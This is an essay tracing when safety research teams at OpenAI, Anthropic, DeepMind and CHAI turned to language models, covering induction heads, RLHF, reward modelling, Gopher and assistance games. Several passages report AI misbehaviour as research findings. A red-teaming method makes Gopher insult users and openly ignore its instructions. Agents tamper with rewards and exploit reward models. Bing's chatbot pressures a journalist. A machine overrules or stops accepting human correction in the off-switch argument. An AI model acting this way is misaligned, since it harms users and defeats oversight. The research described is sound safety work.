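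A two-layer model can form what Elhage and colleagues named an induction head. Suppose a text contains "Mary had a little lamb" and later the word "Mary" again. A head in the first layer records which word came before each word, so the first "had" is marked as following "Mary". When "Mary" appears again, a head in the second layer finds the word marked as following it and makes the model more likely to predict "had" next. The pair of heads can therefore continue a pattern that the model never saw in training. The researchers found similar heads in large models and thought these heads might explain much of how models learn from examples in a prompt.

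The team acknowledged that it had made little progress with the layers that contain the neurons. These layers hold two-thirds of the parameters in an ordinary transformer. Olah's method had relied on neurons that respond to something recognisable, and the team had found few of those in language models. In a later correction, Olah reported that a software bug had hidden some of the interactions between heads in the two-layer model.

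The agenda explanation accounts well for Clarity's delay, since language models were harder to study with its method. It doesn't explain why Olah switched in 2021, when that method still fitted them badly. Engineering capacity doesn't explain the switch either, because a two-layer model is small enough for a student to train and GPT-2 had been available since 2019. He had, however, changed employers. Daniela Amodei described Anthropic as a central pillar of capability research with safety research wrapped around every project. An interpretability researcher at OpenAI could study image models while working beside a language-model team, but that would have been an odd choice at a company organised around language models.

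### Sudden abilities and the case against small models

In February 2022, *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez et al., 2022) made the most direct published argument that safety research needs large models. It argued that scaling laws predict a model's average error very well, but not what the model will be able to do. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit sums right less than 1 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent at 13 billion parameters and 80 percent at 175 billion. If a harmful ability appears in the same way, people who study only small models will miss it.

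To illustrate this, Ganguli and colleagues chose a task that they thought no language model should do. They gave their models short descriptions of people arrested in Florida and asked whether each would reoffend. The 52-billion-parameter model was right 63 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for COMPAS, a commercial tool for scoring defendants. When the description mentioned race, the model's rate of wrongly predicting reoffending was 2.21 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS. The bias began to grow at around 12 billion parameters, so a university group with a 6-billion-parameter model would probably not have seen it.

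The arithmetic example is weaker than it looks, because a sum counts as right only if every digit is right. If the answer has three digits and the model's chance of getting each one right rises from 20 to 43 to 93 percent, its chance of getting the whole sum right rises from 0.8 to 8 to 80 percent. The sum appears to improve suddenly even though accuracy on each digit rose more gradually. Dario Amodei made a similar point to Patel in 2023, saying that the probability a model gives to the correct answer may climb from one in a million to one in a thousand long before the model starts getting the answer right. Researchers who measure that probability in small models may therefore get some warning of a new ability.

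### A new case, or OpenAI counted twice

Anthropic moved to language models in 2021, its first year, by all three markers, but largely with people who had already made the move at OpenAI. Danny Hernandez, who had spoken for Foresight in 2020, was a lead contributor to the paper on predictability and surprise. The founders brought their belief in scaling, but also the skill to train large models and several years of seeing scaling work. Amodei told Patel that they had thought of themselves as people who were good at scaling models and "good at doing safety on top of those models". Nobody can tell from such a group whether belief, skill or experience mattered most.

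Christiano left OpenAI at about the same time as Anthropic's founders. After running the Reflection team, he believed in scaling and had experience with language models, but he went back to theory. Jan Leike, who had come from DeepMind, took over his team and continued working on language models.

Andy Jones was on record as a believer in scaling by July 2020, but while he worked alone he studied it in a board game. At Anthropic he helped build the infrastructure for its language models, and his name is on all three of its early papers. His belief made him want to work on scaling, but he seems to have needed a company with a computing cluster before he could study it in language models.

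Anthropic and OpenAI therefore count as a single case for the belief explanation. Olah's move to language models is the main new observation, and it favours the closeness explanation if closeness includes working somewhere that has only language models to study.

### Safety researchers who built what they studied

Anthropic's founders had helped build the large language models that they were early to study. All four explanations treat these models as an outside development that safety teams noticed sooner or later, which is wrong in the founders' case. When Microsoft was preparing a supercomputer with ten thousand graphics processors for OpenAI, Amodei wanted to use all of them at once to train GPT-3. Many colleagues doubted that it would work, and some wanted to scale up more gradually.

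Belief in scaling therefore helped produce the results it predicted. People who expected large language models to work persuaded a company to pay for one, and the result convinced others. These people were also partly responsible for their own closeness to the results, and for the tools and skills cited as a cause in the engineering explanation. The dates of other groups' moves were not independent of this work either. Ought and Owain Evans took up language models after GPT-3, and would probably have done so later if OpenAI had trained it two years later.

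How much this matters depends on how soon somebody else would have built such a model. Ganguli and colleagues show that about a year after GPT-3, companies in Israel, China, South Korea and the United States announced a burst of models of similar size. Those companies may already have been working toward such models, but a year would also have been about enough time to read the GPT-3 paper, find the money and copy it.

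### Habryka and Christiano on whether RLHF sped up AI

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, an online forum where many safety researchers publish, argued with Christiano about this in early 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT. Habryka said that RLHF was nearly the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He estimated that its effect was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in making AI more capable. He also pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only capability-focused laboratories that had set up their own RLHF systems by then, and he did not count Anthropic separately because so many of its staff were the same people.

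Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded because it was an easy-to-use conversational assistant, released when the public hadn't noticed how good the models had become. He thought training on examples of good dialogue would have had much the same effect, and that people would have noticed by the time of GPT-4 anyway. He was sure somebody would have developed RLHF once it mattered commercially, and thought it better for safety researchers to start early so they could move on to harder problems.

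His claim that imitation would have done nearly as well fits poorly with his own team's 2020 results, in which a small summariser trained with RLHF did better than one ten times larger trained only to imitate. Habryka cited different evidence: Microsoft's erratic Bing chatbot of February 2023, which he believed Microsoft had trained without RLHF. But this was a guess, and others in the discussion thought Microsoft had simply trained the chatbot badly.

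Habryka and Christiano were closer than they first seemed. Habryka was counting all spending on AI, which he guessed was $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so his $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 percent. Christiano said he could probably accept that. Nobody has a good way to check how much releasing ChatGPT brought AGI forward, but Christiano estimated 1 to 4 weeks and Habryka estimated 8 to 16.

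Christiano also conceded that there was a better objection to his and his colleagues' work, which was that people motivated by safety had helped to train language models in the first place. He called this the "big argument for negative impact". His wild guess was that his own work on RLHF and early language models had shortened the time to powerful AI by perhaps a few days. He gave no figure for the group that trained GPT-2 and GPT-3, several of whom went on to found Anthropic. Habryka guessed that the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 had increased investment more than ChatGPT did.

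## 2018 to 2023: DeepMind's two safety teams move at different times

DeepMind's safety researchers could have started on language models at about the same time as OpenAI's. Three DeepMind staff had co-written the 2017 paper on human feedback, and Google paid for their computers. But DeepMind's researchers spent the next three years mostly on agents. One of the two safety teams took up language models in 2021, and the other followed gradually in 2022 and 2023.

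### Reward modelling, 2018

In November 2018, Leike, Krueger and colleagues published *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a plan for using human feedback on much harder tasks than Atari games. Their approach, reward modelling, is a broader form of RLHF in which the user can also train the reward model with demonstrations or examples of the desired end state.

The plan assumes that a machine can learn people's intentions accurately enough and that judging a result is usually easier than producing it. The second assumption fails for yes-or-no questions, since someone who can't work out the answer can't tell whether "yes" is right. Leike and colleagues thought that also asking for an explanation would fix this, because people can usually check an explanation more easily than come up with one.

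Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling for results too complicated for people to judge unaided. People first train agents on easier tasks, then use them to help judge the next agent. For example, a user training an agent to write fantasy novels would take far too long to read every draft, so other agents would summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop, and the user would rely on their reports. Leike and colleagues did not know whether small mistakes by these helpers would grow into large ones as each agent helped train the next.

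They borrowed an analogy from Irving's debate paper to show how far the method might reach. In plain reward modelling, the agent looks for some behaviour x that the user will approve of. A logician would write this as

∃x φ(x)

which means "there is an x for which φ is true". With one helper, the problem becomes

∃x ∀y φ(x, y)

The agent now needs an x that holds up for every y the helper might reply with, like a novel that survives every criticism. Each further layer of helpers adds another "there is" or "for all", and enough of these can express almost anything mathematicians care about.

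The long-term plans of the two laboratories were therefore quite similar, and both would eventually require machines that handle language well. Leike's two main examples were an agent that writes a fantasy novel and an agent that does experiments and reports them in a research paper. But the experiments behind the plan used Atari games. In one, the researchers froze a finished reward model and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The reward model's estimate of the agent's performance kept rising while the agent's real score in the game collapsed. Learned rewards matched the true score well in BeamRider, Hero and Q\*bert, and badly in Breakout, Private Eye and Montezuma's Revenge. Irving and Amodei co-authored this work, although Irving was already running a language team at OpenAI.

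Leike and colleagues listed ten approaches to the problems they expected, only one of which was natural language. They thought people might use it to give an agent instructions and feedback. They also pointed out that films and prose contain a lot of information about what people want, and that an agent might learn some of it without labels. The alternative was to pay people to annotate the material, which they estimated would cost about $50 million in total for all the films over 40 minutes long in the Internet Movie Database.

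A long-term need for language was evidently not enough to make a team move to language models. The two plans differed in how much researchers could do without language. Irving and Christiano could make only limited progress with debates about handwritten digits. The problems that worried Leike, such as agents that exploit errors in a reward model, also occur in Atari games, where researchers can check the true score. The agenda explanation works better as the claim that teams moved early when their method could not progress without language.

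DeepMind's safety researchers did not oppose scale in 2018. Leike and colleagues credited major improvements in reinforcement learning to spreading training across many machines. But they thought clean, well-understood designs would be easier to trust than "training a big blob of parameters end-to-end". Amodei's unpublished document on scaling had used the same image of a blob approvingly.

Agents remained the main subject for two more years. Victoria Krakovna and others at DeepMind looked for ways to stop an agent from causing irreversible side effects. Tom Everitt had joined DeepMind, and in 2019 he and his colleagues used causal diagrams to work out when an agent would have an incentive to tamper with its own reward. In April 2020 Krakovna and others described how agents earn rewards in ways nobody intended. In November 2020 Jonathan Uesato and colleagues were still testing how to keep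 agents in simulated environments from interfering with human feedback.

### What DeepMind's leaders believed

In July 2020, in the discussion Andy Jones started, Branwen wrote that DeepMind did not believe in the scaling hypothesis the way Sutskever and Amodei did. He meant Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, in particular, and was unsure about Shane Legg, a co-founder and co-author of the reward-modelling paper. Branwen thought that Hassabis's plan to replicate the brain module by module would take another decade or two if all went well, and that DeepMind had no reason to gamble on a faster approach because it had Google's funding.

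Branwen had never worked at DeepMind, but Hassabis has since confirmed part of the story. He told the journalist Sebastian Mallaby that he had misjudged language models in two ways, according to *The Infinity Machine*, an excerpt in UX Magazine from Mallaby's 2026 book. First, he had thought a system had to act in the world to understand it, because someone who had only read about glasses would probably not know that they smash when dropped, or how heavy one feels. He now thinks the people who rate a model's answers pass on some of their own experience. Second, he had assumed human behaviour was too varied for any available amount of text to cover. He would have guessed that describing it took something like 10^50 bits, but the roughly 14 trillion words on the internet seem to capture most of it.

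Hassabis said this after ChatGPT, so hindsight may have shaped his account. But Mallaby also quotes the business plan from DeepMind's founding in 2010, ten years before GPT-3. The plan lists the idea that language is intelligence expressed among "mistaken yet highly influential hypotheses."

Both of Hassabis's reasons reflect a doubt that text contains enough to learn from, and they have little to do with brain modules. A person could hold that view and still expect scale to work very well for an agent in a simulated world. It is therefore more accurate to say that DeepMind's chief executive did not believe in scaling *text* than that DeepMind did not believe in scaling.

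A former employee blamed the culture instead in *Why didn't DeepMind build GPT3?*, an essay written after the release of ChatGPT. DeepMind clearly had the talent and resources, this person wrote, but its researchers wanted papers in elite venues, where reviewers often reject engineering for lack of novelty. The essay also says that GPT-3 had no target as obvious as beating the Go champion, and that OpenAI was better at engineering and, in 2019, had something to prove. Mallaby's book also supports this explanation. In a passage quoted in a LessWrong *Book review*, he writes that Hassabis and his colleagues "disparaged OpenAI's work as engineering-led". Culture and belief are hard to separate here, because people who look down on engineering won't expect much from it.

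DeepMind shifted towards scaling within months of GPT-3. In 2022, after DeepMind had released another language model, Chinchilla, Branwen wrote that DeepMind and Google Brain had both moved enormously towards scaling since May 2020, DeepMind fairly quickly. He said he did not know enough about either laboratory to say whether its people were fully convinced.

### Irving and Gopher

Irving had arrived at DeepMind in October 2019 with his memo in favour of scaling language models. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) describes Gopher, the first very large language model that DeepMind built. The paper dates Gopher to December 2020, but it was not published until a year later. The team had collected the web pages used to train Gopher in November 2020, about six months after the GPT-3 paper came out.

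DeepMind trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. By the usual estimate, this took about 5,800 petaflop/s-days of compute, or 1.6 times as much as GPT-3. Gopher beat the best earlier language models on about 81 percent of the tasks where results could be compared. Increasing model size greatly improved reading comprehension and fact-checking, but helped less with logic and mathematics.

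Rae and colleagues wrote that language models are a powerful tool for developing safe AI and that this was "a central motivation of our work". They argued that debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling all require a model that can follow human discussion, so safety researchers need highly capable models. Irving is listed first among those credited with writing the discussion where this claim appears, and he is the paper's last author, a position that usually goes to a senior researcher. He certainly had the safety motive, but the paper doesn't show how many of its dozens of other authors shared it.

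He also did a good deal of the capability work. He helped to design the model and its training, and worked on using less precise numbers in training to save memory. As with GPT-2 at OpenAI, a safety researcher helped to build the better language model he wanted. In his 2022 interview with Filan, Irving conceded that such work could speed up AGI, because methods that let weak human feedback steer a powerful system also make the system more useful. He said he saw no way to solve the whole problem without such methods, and had chosen to accept the risk.

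The Gopher team turned the model into a chatbot with a prompt that asked for respectful, polite and inclusive answers. Larger models gave more toxic replies to toxic text without the prompt, but when it was used, toxicity tended to fall slightly with size, as Askell and colleagues also found at Anthropic. The team then fine-tuned a second version on about 5 billion tokens of dialogue and was surprised that people had no preference between the two in 1,400 comparisons. The prompted chatbot remained unreliable. It said that Naomi Osaka had won the 2021 US Open, although its training text was from 2020 and it couldn't have known the result. When the user asked whether it was uncertain about any of its answers, it said no.

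### From "language agents" to Sparrow

Zachary Kenton, Everitt, Irving and three colleagues published "Alignment of Language Agents" in March 2021. They defined a language agent as a system that can act only by producing text. Contrary to *Concrete Problems*, they argued that such a system could do serious harm by deceiving or manipulating people. Its designers might cause this unintentionally by specifying its training data or objective badly. Everitt's survey three years earlier had hardly mentioned language.

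This paper was conceptual, and writing it didn't require Gopher. The experiments came in 2022, starting in February with "Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models", by Ethan Perez and others. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its faults. Redwood Research had paid people to do this, but Perez and his colleagues used a language model.

As Irving explained the method to Filan, the attacking model gets a prompt as simple as "List of questions to ask someone", followed by the number 1, and continues the list until it has written something like a million questions. The target model answers them all, and a classifier flags the answers that look bad. The researchers also used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to make the attacker better at causing failures. The classifier can raise plenty of false alarms, because people can check what it flags, but it must not miss many real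 failures.

The attack produced tens of thousands of offensive replies from the Gopher chatbot, which recited discriminatory jokes from its training data and insulted the user. It sometimes mentioned its instructions just before breaking them, and began one reply with "Ignoring your request to not discuss political, social, and religious issues".

GopherCite, from March 2022, was a version of Gopher that supported its answers with quotations. Irving wanted it partly for debate, because a debate has to end in facts that the judge can check, and few interesting facts are already known to everybody. GopherCite also addressed a problem from his years at OpenAI. His team there had chosen summarisation because a judge would supposedly need only the article. But good summaries often explain jargon or convert a sum into another currency, which requires information that isn't in the article.

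In September 2022 DeepMind introduced Sparrow, a chatbot that researchers trained with RLHF to follow a list of rules. Rohin Shah, who led DeepMind's other safety team, told Wiblin and Harris (2023), in *Rohin Shah on DeepMind*, that an answer can be bad for so many reasons that a single judgment of good or bad is hard to learn from. Raters therefore also judged answers on separate rules, such as whether an answer gave medical advice. Sparrow's evidence supported its answers to factual questions 78 percent of the time. People who tried to make it break its rules succeeded in 8 percent of attempts. OpenAI released ChatGPT about two months after DeepMind introduced Sparrow.

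### The other team

In the spring of 2022 DeepMind advertised jobs in both safety teams and explained how they differed. The Alignment team came up with approaches, and Irving's Scalable Alignment team tried to get the best ones to work on the strongest models available. Scalable Alignment had a few large projects and worked "primarily with large language models". The Alignment team had many small projects and relied mostly on abstract arguments to judge whether an idea would scale, which was quicker but gave it less feedback from reality.

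The post describes seven of the Alignment team's current projects. Three were mainly conceptual, including one that investigated how likely various alignment plans are to succeed. Of the four experimental projects, only one was explicitly about large language models, and its aim was to develop tools for understanding how they work. Another was about grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and then, much later, suddenly learns the general rule. New engineers could expect to work mostly with smaller models, though a few projects used DeepMind's largest.

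The team's organisation made a sudden move unlikely, because anyone could start a project by convincing their manager it was worth doing and finding enough collaborators. According to the post, the team had shifted away from some of its earlier topics over the previous year.

Its papers moved gradually toward language models. In October 2022 Shah and colleagues published a study of systems that learn the wrong goal even though their designers specified the right one. Most of the examples were agents, but one was the language model Gopher, which had learned to ask for the values of unknown quantities before doing a sum and still asked a question when there were none. A month later, Uesato and others compared ways of giving a language model feedback on mathematical word problems. In July 2023, members of both teams examined how Chinchilla picks an answer to multiple-choice questions. Yet the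 project Shah had been most involved in that year was on grokking, and he said it had not quite led to anything useful for alignment.

In the June 2023 interview, Shah said that DeepMind's safety researchers worked mainly on interpretability, improving human feedback, and testing whether models could do dangerous things. By then people did all three largely with language models. He was describing both teams, though, so this doesn't establish how much of his own team's work used language models.

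| | Scalable Alignment | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| First safety paper on language models | March 2021 | October 2022 |
| Standing group for them | By spring 2022 | No separate group advertised in 2022 |
| Most of the output | 2022 at the latest | Probably 2023 |

These dates are approximate. Kenton later published with Shah, so the March 2021 paper could also count as the Alignment team's first. A different DeepMind group, which worked on making AI robust, published a study of bias in language models in 2020. If that counts as safety research, DeepMind's first paper came even earlier.

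The two teams had the same employer and could both use Gopher, so neither the leaders' beliefs nor access to a model explains the gap of a year or more between them. Shah doesn't seem to have been sceptical about progress either. He told Wiblin and Harris that the excitement in 2023 puzzled some colleagues, who thought it had been "so obviously predictable" a year or two earlier, and that he partly agreed. He also thought some safety research needs the most capable models, since a better model gives better criticisms of another model's answers.

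As at OpenAI, the team whose method consisted of people and machines talking moved to language models first. The hiring post also suggests a more mundane reason for the move. A team whose job is to try things on the strongest models available will have to work on language models once those are the strongest, whatever its members think about debate.

### Did early moving belong to people or to laboratories?

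Irving left OpenAI for DeepMind in 2019, and Leike left DeepMind for OpenAI early in 2021. If an early move to language models depended on the researcher, each should have carried on as before, whereas if it depended on the laboratory, each should have done what his new colleagues were doing.

Irving told Filan that his work at DeepMind continued what he had begun at OpenAI and was at first purely about language. The safety researchers he joined were studying agents. Within three years, DeepMind had a team doing the kind of work he had done at OpenAI.

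Leike had worked on agents at DeepMind, but the OpenAI team he took over from Christiano already worked on language models. He joined that work and became a senior author on the InstructGPT paper. He also kept pursuing his 2018 plan. In September 2021 he and others at OpenAI published a system that summarises whole books by summarising short passages and then summarising the summaries. Rae and colleagues described this as recursive reward modelling. Leike's imaginary novelist had needed a helper that could summarise a plot, and this system could do that.

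Too much changed between the two moves to conclude that Irving was a natural early mover and Leike was not. Irving left OpenAI before GPT-3, and Leike joined after it. Leike may have gone there because he wanted to work on language models, in which case working there didn't change his mind. If he had stayed at DeepMind, he would have had Gopher to work with and might have moved to language models there. OpenAI also had trained labellers, working code and strong models, and it had a vacancy for somebody senior because Christiano and Anthropic's founders had just left.

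Irving's influence at DeepMind is also hard to isolate. He had been there for seven months when the GPT-3 paper came out, and for about 13 when the Gopher team gathered its web pages. It may take a year to persuade a laboratory and build the tools, or his memo may have achieved little until GPT-3 proved him right. No published account settles which. DeepMind would very probably have built a large language model after GPT-3 without him, because Google's competitors were building them. It is less clear that it would have had a safety team ready to experiment on one, since Shah's team had the same model and took longer.

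## 2020 to 2026: the late movers, CHAI and MIRI

DeepMind's slower safety team had Gopher to work with, but CHAI and MIRI had no large model of their own. Language models were still a small part of their work when ChatGPT came out. Their leaders had different reasons. CHAI's founder has said for years that he doesn't believe in scaling. MIRI's leaders thought current methods might well lead to something very powerful, but doubted that anybody could make it safe.

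### How an assistance game works

Stuart Russell, who founded CHAI in 2016 and co-wrote the standard university textbook on AI, thinks most AI research makes the mistake of giving a machine a fixed objective, which it then pursues as well as it can, even in ways people would hate. *CHAI Progress Report* (Russell, 2022) proposed a different model, in which the machine's objective is to help people get the future they prefer, but it is uncertain what they prefer and has to treat their behaviour as evidence. In the mathematical version, called an assistance game, the person and the machine share a single payoff, which is how well things turn out for the person, and only the person knows what it depends on.

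Suppose a household robot is deciding whether to throw out a pile of papers. By its estimate, there is a 60 percent chance that the papers are rubbish, in which case throwing them out is worth 10 to their owner. There is a 40 percent chance that she needs them, in which case it is worth −10. Leaving them alone is worth 0. The robot can act at once, or it can announce its plan and let her stop it:

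act at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

let her decide: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot does better by letting her decide, so it has no reason to disable its off switch. In DeepMind's 2017 gridworld, by contrast, the agent had a fixed reward and could only lose points by being interrupted.

Suppose the owner takes a sheet from the pile and puts it on her desk. If she is three times as likely to do this when she needs the papers as when they are rubbish, the chance that they are rubbish falls from 60 to 33 percent. Throwing them out would now do harm on average (−3.3), and the robot has learned this without asking her.

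Owners also make mistakes. If the owner is wrong a fraction e of the time, letting her decide is worth 6 − 10e in the original example, which is better than acting at once if e is below 40 percent. But a robot that is 95 percent sure the papers are rubbish should overrule any owner who is wrong more than 5 percent of the time. That is sensible if the robot has good reason to be so sure. If its designers gave it bad assumptions about what people want, it could become very confident about something false and ignore the owner's corrections.

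Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, made this objection and called it "fully updated deference". He argued that once a machine has learned everything it can from people, it has no further reason to let them correct it. Russell's report says only that such machines are provably beneficial "under some conditions", which include good starting assumptions about people.

Rohin Shah and others at CHAI used a more everyday example in a 2020 paper. A robot has to bake a pie for someone who is busy, and it doesn't know which filling she wants. It can make the dough now and ask about the filling later. A system that had to learn a complete reward before acting would miss this plan. Neither the pie example nor the pile of papers requires a language model, and a researcher can study the whole problem in a small simulated kitchen.

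### Why provable safety favours systems people understand

A proof about an assistance game assumes that the machine has certain beliefs and a certain objective. To apply the proof to a real machine, someone has to check that the machine has them. An engineer can read them directly from a program that has an explicit list of possible preferences, a probability for each and a procedure for choosing the best action. Nobody knows how to find them among the 175 billion parameters of GPT-3. RLHF may make such a model behave helpfully in every test, but a proof is supposed to cover untested cases too.

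Russell (2023), in *Progress Report*, made provable reliability a major thread of CHAI's work. He argued that it must be possible to prove that a system will work even in unexpected situations, because seeming to work isn't enough. His example was the attack on superhuman Go programs by Adam Gleave and others, which used a strategy no human player would fall for.

In July 2023 Russell took the argument to a US Senate subcommittee. He explained in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* that for most of AI's history, researchers broke intelligence into parts, worked out the mathematics of each part and put them together, much as aeronautical engineers do. They could usually predict whether a change to the design would help. Deep learning replaced this with enormous numbers of small adjustments to a network whose workings remain a mystery.

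Russell also objected to language models in particular. They learn by imitating people's writing, and people write to get things, such as a job, a vote or a spouse. A model that imitates them well may also pick up their goals. In an assistance game, a machine may help someone find a spouse, but it should not seek one for itself. His example was the Bing chatbot, which spent pages telling the journalist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Russell saw no obvious solution except to abandon language models in their present form as a route to general AI. He admitted that some of his evidence about how the models work inside was anecdotal.

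This is a good reason not to build language models but a much weaker reason not to study them, because companies were going to build them anyway, and somebody who thinks a system is unsafe can do useful work by showing how it fails. CHAI's researchers did that with Go programs in 2022, but hardly did it with language models until 2023.

### Counting CHAI's papers

The count below uses CHAI's two progress reports to measure its move to language models. A paper counts as language-model work if its title names a language model or a language task, or if its main experiments use a language model. Each title is counted once.

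| | July 2020 to December 2021 | May 2022 to April 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers, by CHAI's own total | 54 | 32 (by students) |
| Language-model papers | 2 | 1 |
| Share | 4 percent | 3 percent |

The two papers in the earlier period are by Dan Hendrycks, Jacob Steinhardt and colleagues, and describe tests for language models. Lawrence Chan wrote the one in the later period with Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research and two others. They found that people are worse than even fairly small language models at guessing the next token. Chan also wrote a paper with Richard Ngo and Sören Mindermann about how trained networks in general might become misaligned. Including it would raise the later period's share to 6 percent.

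These shares are rough, but no reasonable correction would raise them from 3 or 4 percent to a majority. The reports list some papers twice, the totals cover slightly different groups of people, and the first four months of 2022 fall into neither period. Papers also take months to write, so a count that stops in April 2023 could include little work responding to ChatGPT, released in November 2022.

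Most of the other papers were about reinforcement learning, imitation, cooperation between agents, and recommender systems, the programs that choose what people see on social media. Russell thought recommender systems showed that people already had AI they couldn't handle, because these systems pursue a fixed objective such as "engagement" and choose what half the planet reads and watches. So CHAI was studying AI that people actually used, and far more people used recommender systems than GPT-3 in 2021.

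CHAI's annual workshop in June 2023 drew over 200 people, more than in any previous year, and language-model alignment was one of its eight subjects.

### Two groups at one university

Hendrycks was a doctoral student at Berkeley, where Steinhardt, a co-author of *Concrete Problems*, had become a professor. In August 2020, a little over two months after the GPT-3 paper, they and their colleagues released a test of whether language models can predict people's moral judgments. A month later they released a test with multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. GPT-3 answered about 44 percent correctly, compared with 25 percent for random guessing, and its smaller versions did little better than chance.

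Judged by their first papers on language models, some Berkeley researchers moved in 2020, while most of CHAI had not moved by early 2023. Both groups were at a university and had less compute than companies did. Hendrycks and Steinhardt did not need to train anything like GPT-3, because a test only requires access to a model. CHAI's students could have done the same, so neither engineering nor closeness explains the difference.

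Hendrycks and Steinhardt, who moved early, believed somewhat more strongly in scaling than the late movers did, but they also published doubts about it that turned out to be much too strong. In March 2021 they and others released MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems, and wrote that scaling alone was solving most other text tasks but not this one. Extrapolating from the models they had, they estimated that a model would need about 10^35 parameters to get 40 percent right. In June 2022 Google's Minerva got 50 percent with 540 billion parameters and a lot of extra training on mathematical text.

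Hendrycks and Steinhardt's method explains more. They looked for ways in which current machine-learning systems fail, and didn't much mind which systems they studied. Of six papers Steinhardt's group produced around the start of 2022, two were about language. One of these described a system that reads two large collections of text and describes in English how they differ. It found, for example, that the spam in one dataset contained a lot of hyperlinks. Another of the six, about agents, included a traffic simulator in which larger networks learned to block cars from joining a motorway, which let the cars already on it go faster. A group that works this way will take up language models as soon as they become interesting, and can keep its other projects going.

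At OpenAI, the explanation based on research agendas applied to a team whose method needed language. In Berkeley, a method held people back from moving to language models. Even when a group's work doesn't require conversation, it has a reason to avoid language models if it wants proofs and a reason to seek them out if it collects examples of failures.

The comparison is imperfect. Andrew Critch of CHAI co-authored the test of moral judgments, and CHAI's report lists both 2020 tests among its publications. Students also choose their supervisors, and somebody who arrived at Berkeley in 2019 with an interest in large networks was probably more likely to choose Steinhardt than Russell.

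### Russell on scaling, 2019 to 2026

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell wrote that general AI would require several conceptual breakthroughs and that faster computers would not provide them. The breakthroughs he listed included understanding language and learning that builds on prior knowledge.

Four years later, after GPT-4, Russell told the Senate much the same. He thought language models were "probably a piece of the AGI puzzle" but that more data and computing power were unlikely to be enough. He wanted a design that guarantees a consistent internal model of the world, a cumulative way of learning, and a way to plan over long periods. He said language models had no memory beyond the text in front of them, and that they pushed every input through a fixed number of layers, so they couldn't stop and think. They still got long additions wrong after seeing millions of examples.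 He also said nobody had any idea how a language model could achieve something like LIGO, the observatory that detected gravitational waves.

Some of these criticisms soon became outdated. Models that write out intermediate steps can spend longer on harder problems, which answers much of the complaint about layers. Later models can also add numbers. Russell himself had warned the senators not to rely on his doubts. In September 1933, Lord Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine", and Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day.

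In January 2026 Russell told the German business newspaper Handelsblatt (2026) that reasoning models are closer to AGI than pure language models but probably still not enough. His gut feeling was that the missing breakthroughs had about a 25 percent chance of coming before the investment bubble bursts. He described reasoning models as language models combined with classical algorithms that work through many possible steps. He thus gave older AI much of the credit, though most reasoning models learn to write out their steps through reinforcement learning and have no separate search program.

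He was blunter a few weeks later. "I've never really bought into this scaling argument," he said before an AI summit in India, according to Infinity Compliance's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of $3 trillion AI bubble*. His 2019 book and 2023 testimony support this claim.

According to Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell* (2026), a summary of his appearance on the AI Futures podcast, Russell's technical argument is that the field has been training circuits since 2012, even though programs can express far more. A short program can add numbers of any length by repeating one step, whereas a circuit of fixed size can only add numbers up to a certain length. Russell thinks current systems may need billions of examples of something a person learns from four or five, and that scaling hides the problem. He compared scaling to seeing a steam generator the size of a living room and building bigger and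 bigger ones until you have a power station.

One objection is that a language model that reads its own output can also repeat a step many times, so the limit on one pass through the network isn't a limit on the whole system. Russell answered that when scaling language models ran into diminishing returns, people began to claim that scaling reasoning models would be enough, and he thinks that is wrong too. Models have kept improving quickly since then. Much of the improvement came from new kinds of training as well as from size, so it is better evidence against his claim of diminishing returns than against his claim that scale alone won't be enough.

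The belief explanation fits CHAI, because Russell, a documented sceptic of scaling, led the group and it moved late. But his doubts about scaling and his preference for provable systems seem to come from the same idea, that people should design intelligence from parts they understand. Someone who holds this idea will probably expect less from large networks and also like them less. CHAI's case alone is not enough to determine whether his doubts or his preference mattered more.

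### The case for CHAI's approach, and its link to RLHF

Critics have called assistance games mostly irrelevant to modern deep learning. Shah, who has worked on both, rejects this. He separates the question of what an AI system should do from the question of how to get it to do that. Assistance games are an answer to the first question and deep learning is an answer to the second, so researchers can use deep learning to solve an assistance game, as he and several CHAI colleagues have done. Russell likewise describes assistance games as strictly more general than the standard model of AI.

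CHAI's people also did early work on learning from human feedback. In the summer of 2017, when Christiano and colleagues published their Atari results, Dorsa Sadigh, Anca Dragan and others at Berkeley published a method for learning what people want from a car by asking them to compare short simulated drives. Dragan was one of CHAI's faculty. In 2020 she, Hong Jun Jeon and Smitha Milli showed that many kinds of feedback have the same mathematical form. If a person chooses c from a set of options, then

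P(c) = exp(βR(c)) / (sum of exp(βR) over all the options)

where R is the reward of an option and β measures how reliably the person chooses. With two video clips and β equal to 1, this is exactly the formula behind RLHF. A demonstration is a choice from everything the person could have done. Someone who presses an off switch is choosing between a robot that carries on and a robot that stops, which is also evidence about the reward.

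ChatGPT is an assistant that waits for a request and tries to help, which is closer to what Russell recommended than to an agent with a fixed objective of its own. Shah counts that as a successful prediction, but he doubts that CHAI's papers contributed much to it and concludes that the research looks less useful in hindsight. He now spends most of his time on the second question, which he considers more pressing.

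The defence answers the charge of irrelevance, but it gives researchers a reason to move to language models late. A student who expects results about assistance games to hold for any machine can keep working in a simulated kitchen. The theory's generality also doesn't extend to the proofs, because nobody can check that a large network trained to play the game has the beliefs and the aim that the proofs assume.

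### CHAI's later language work, and where its people went

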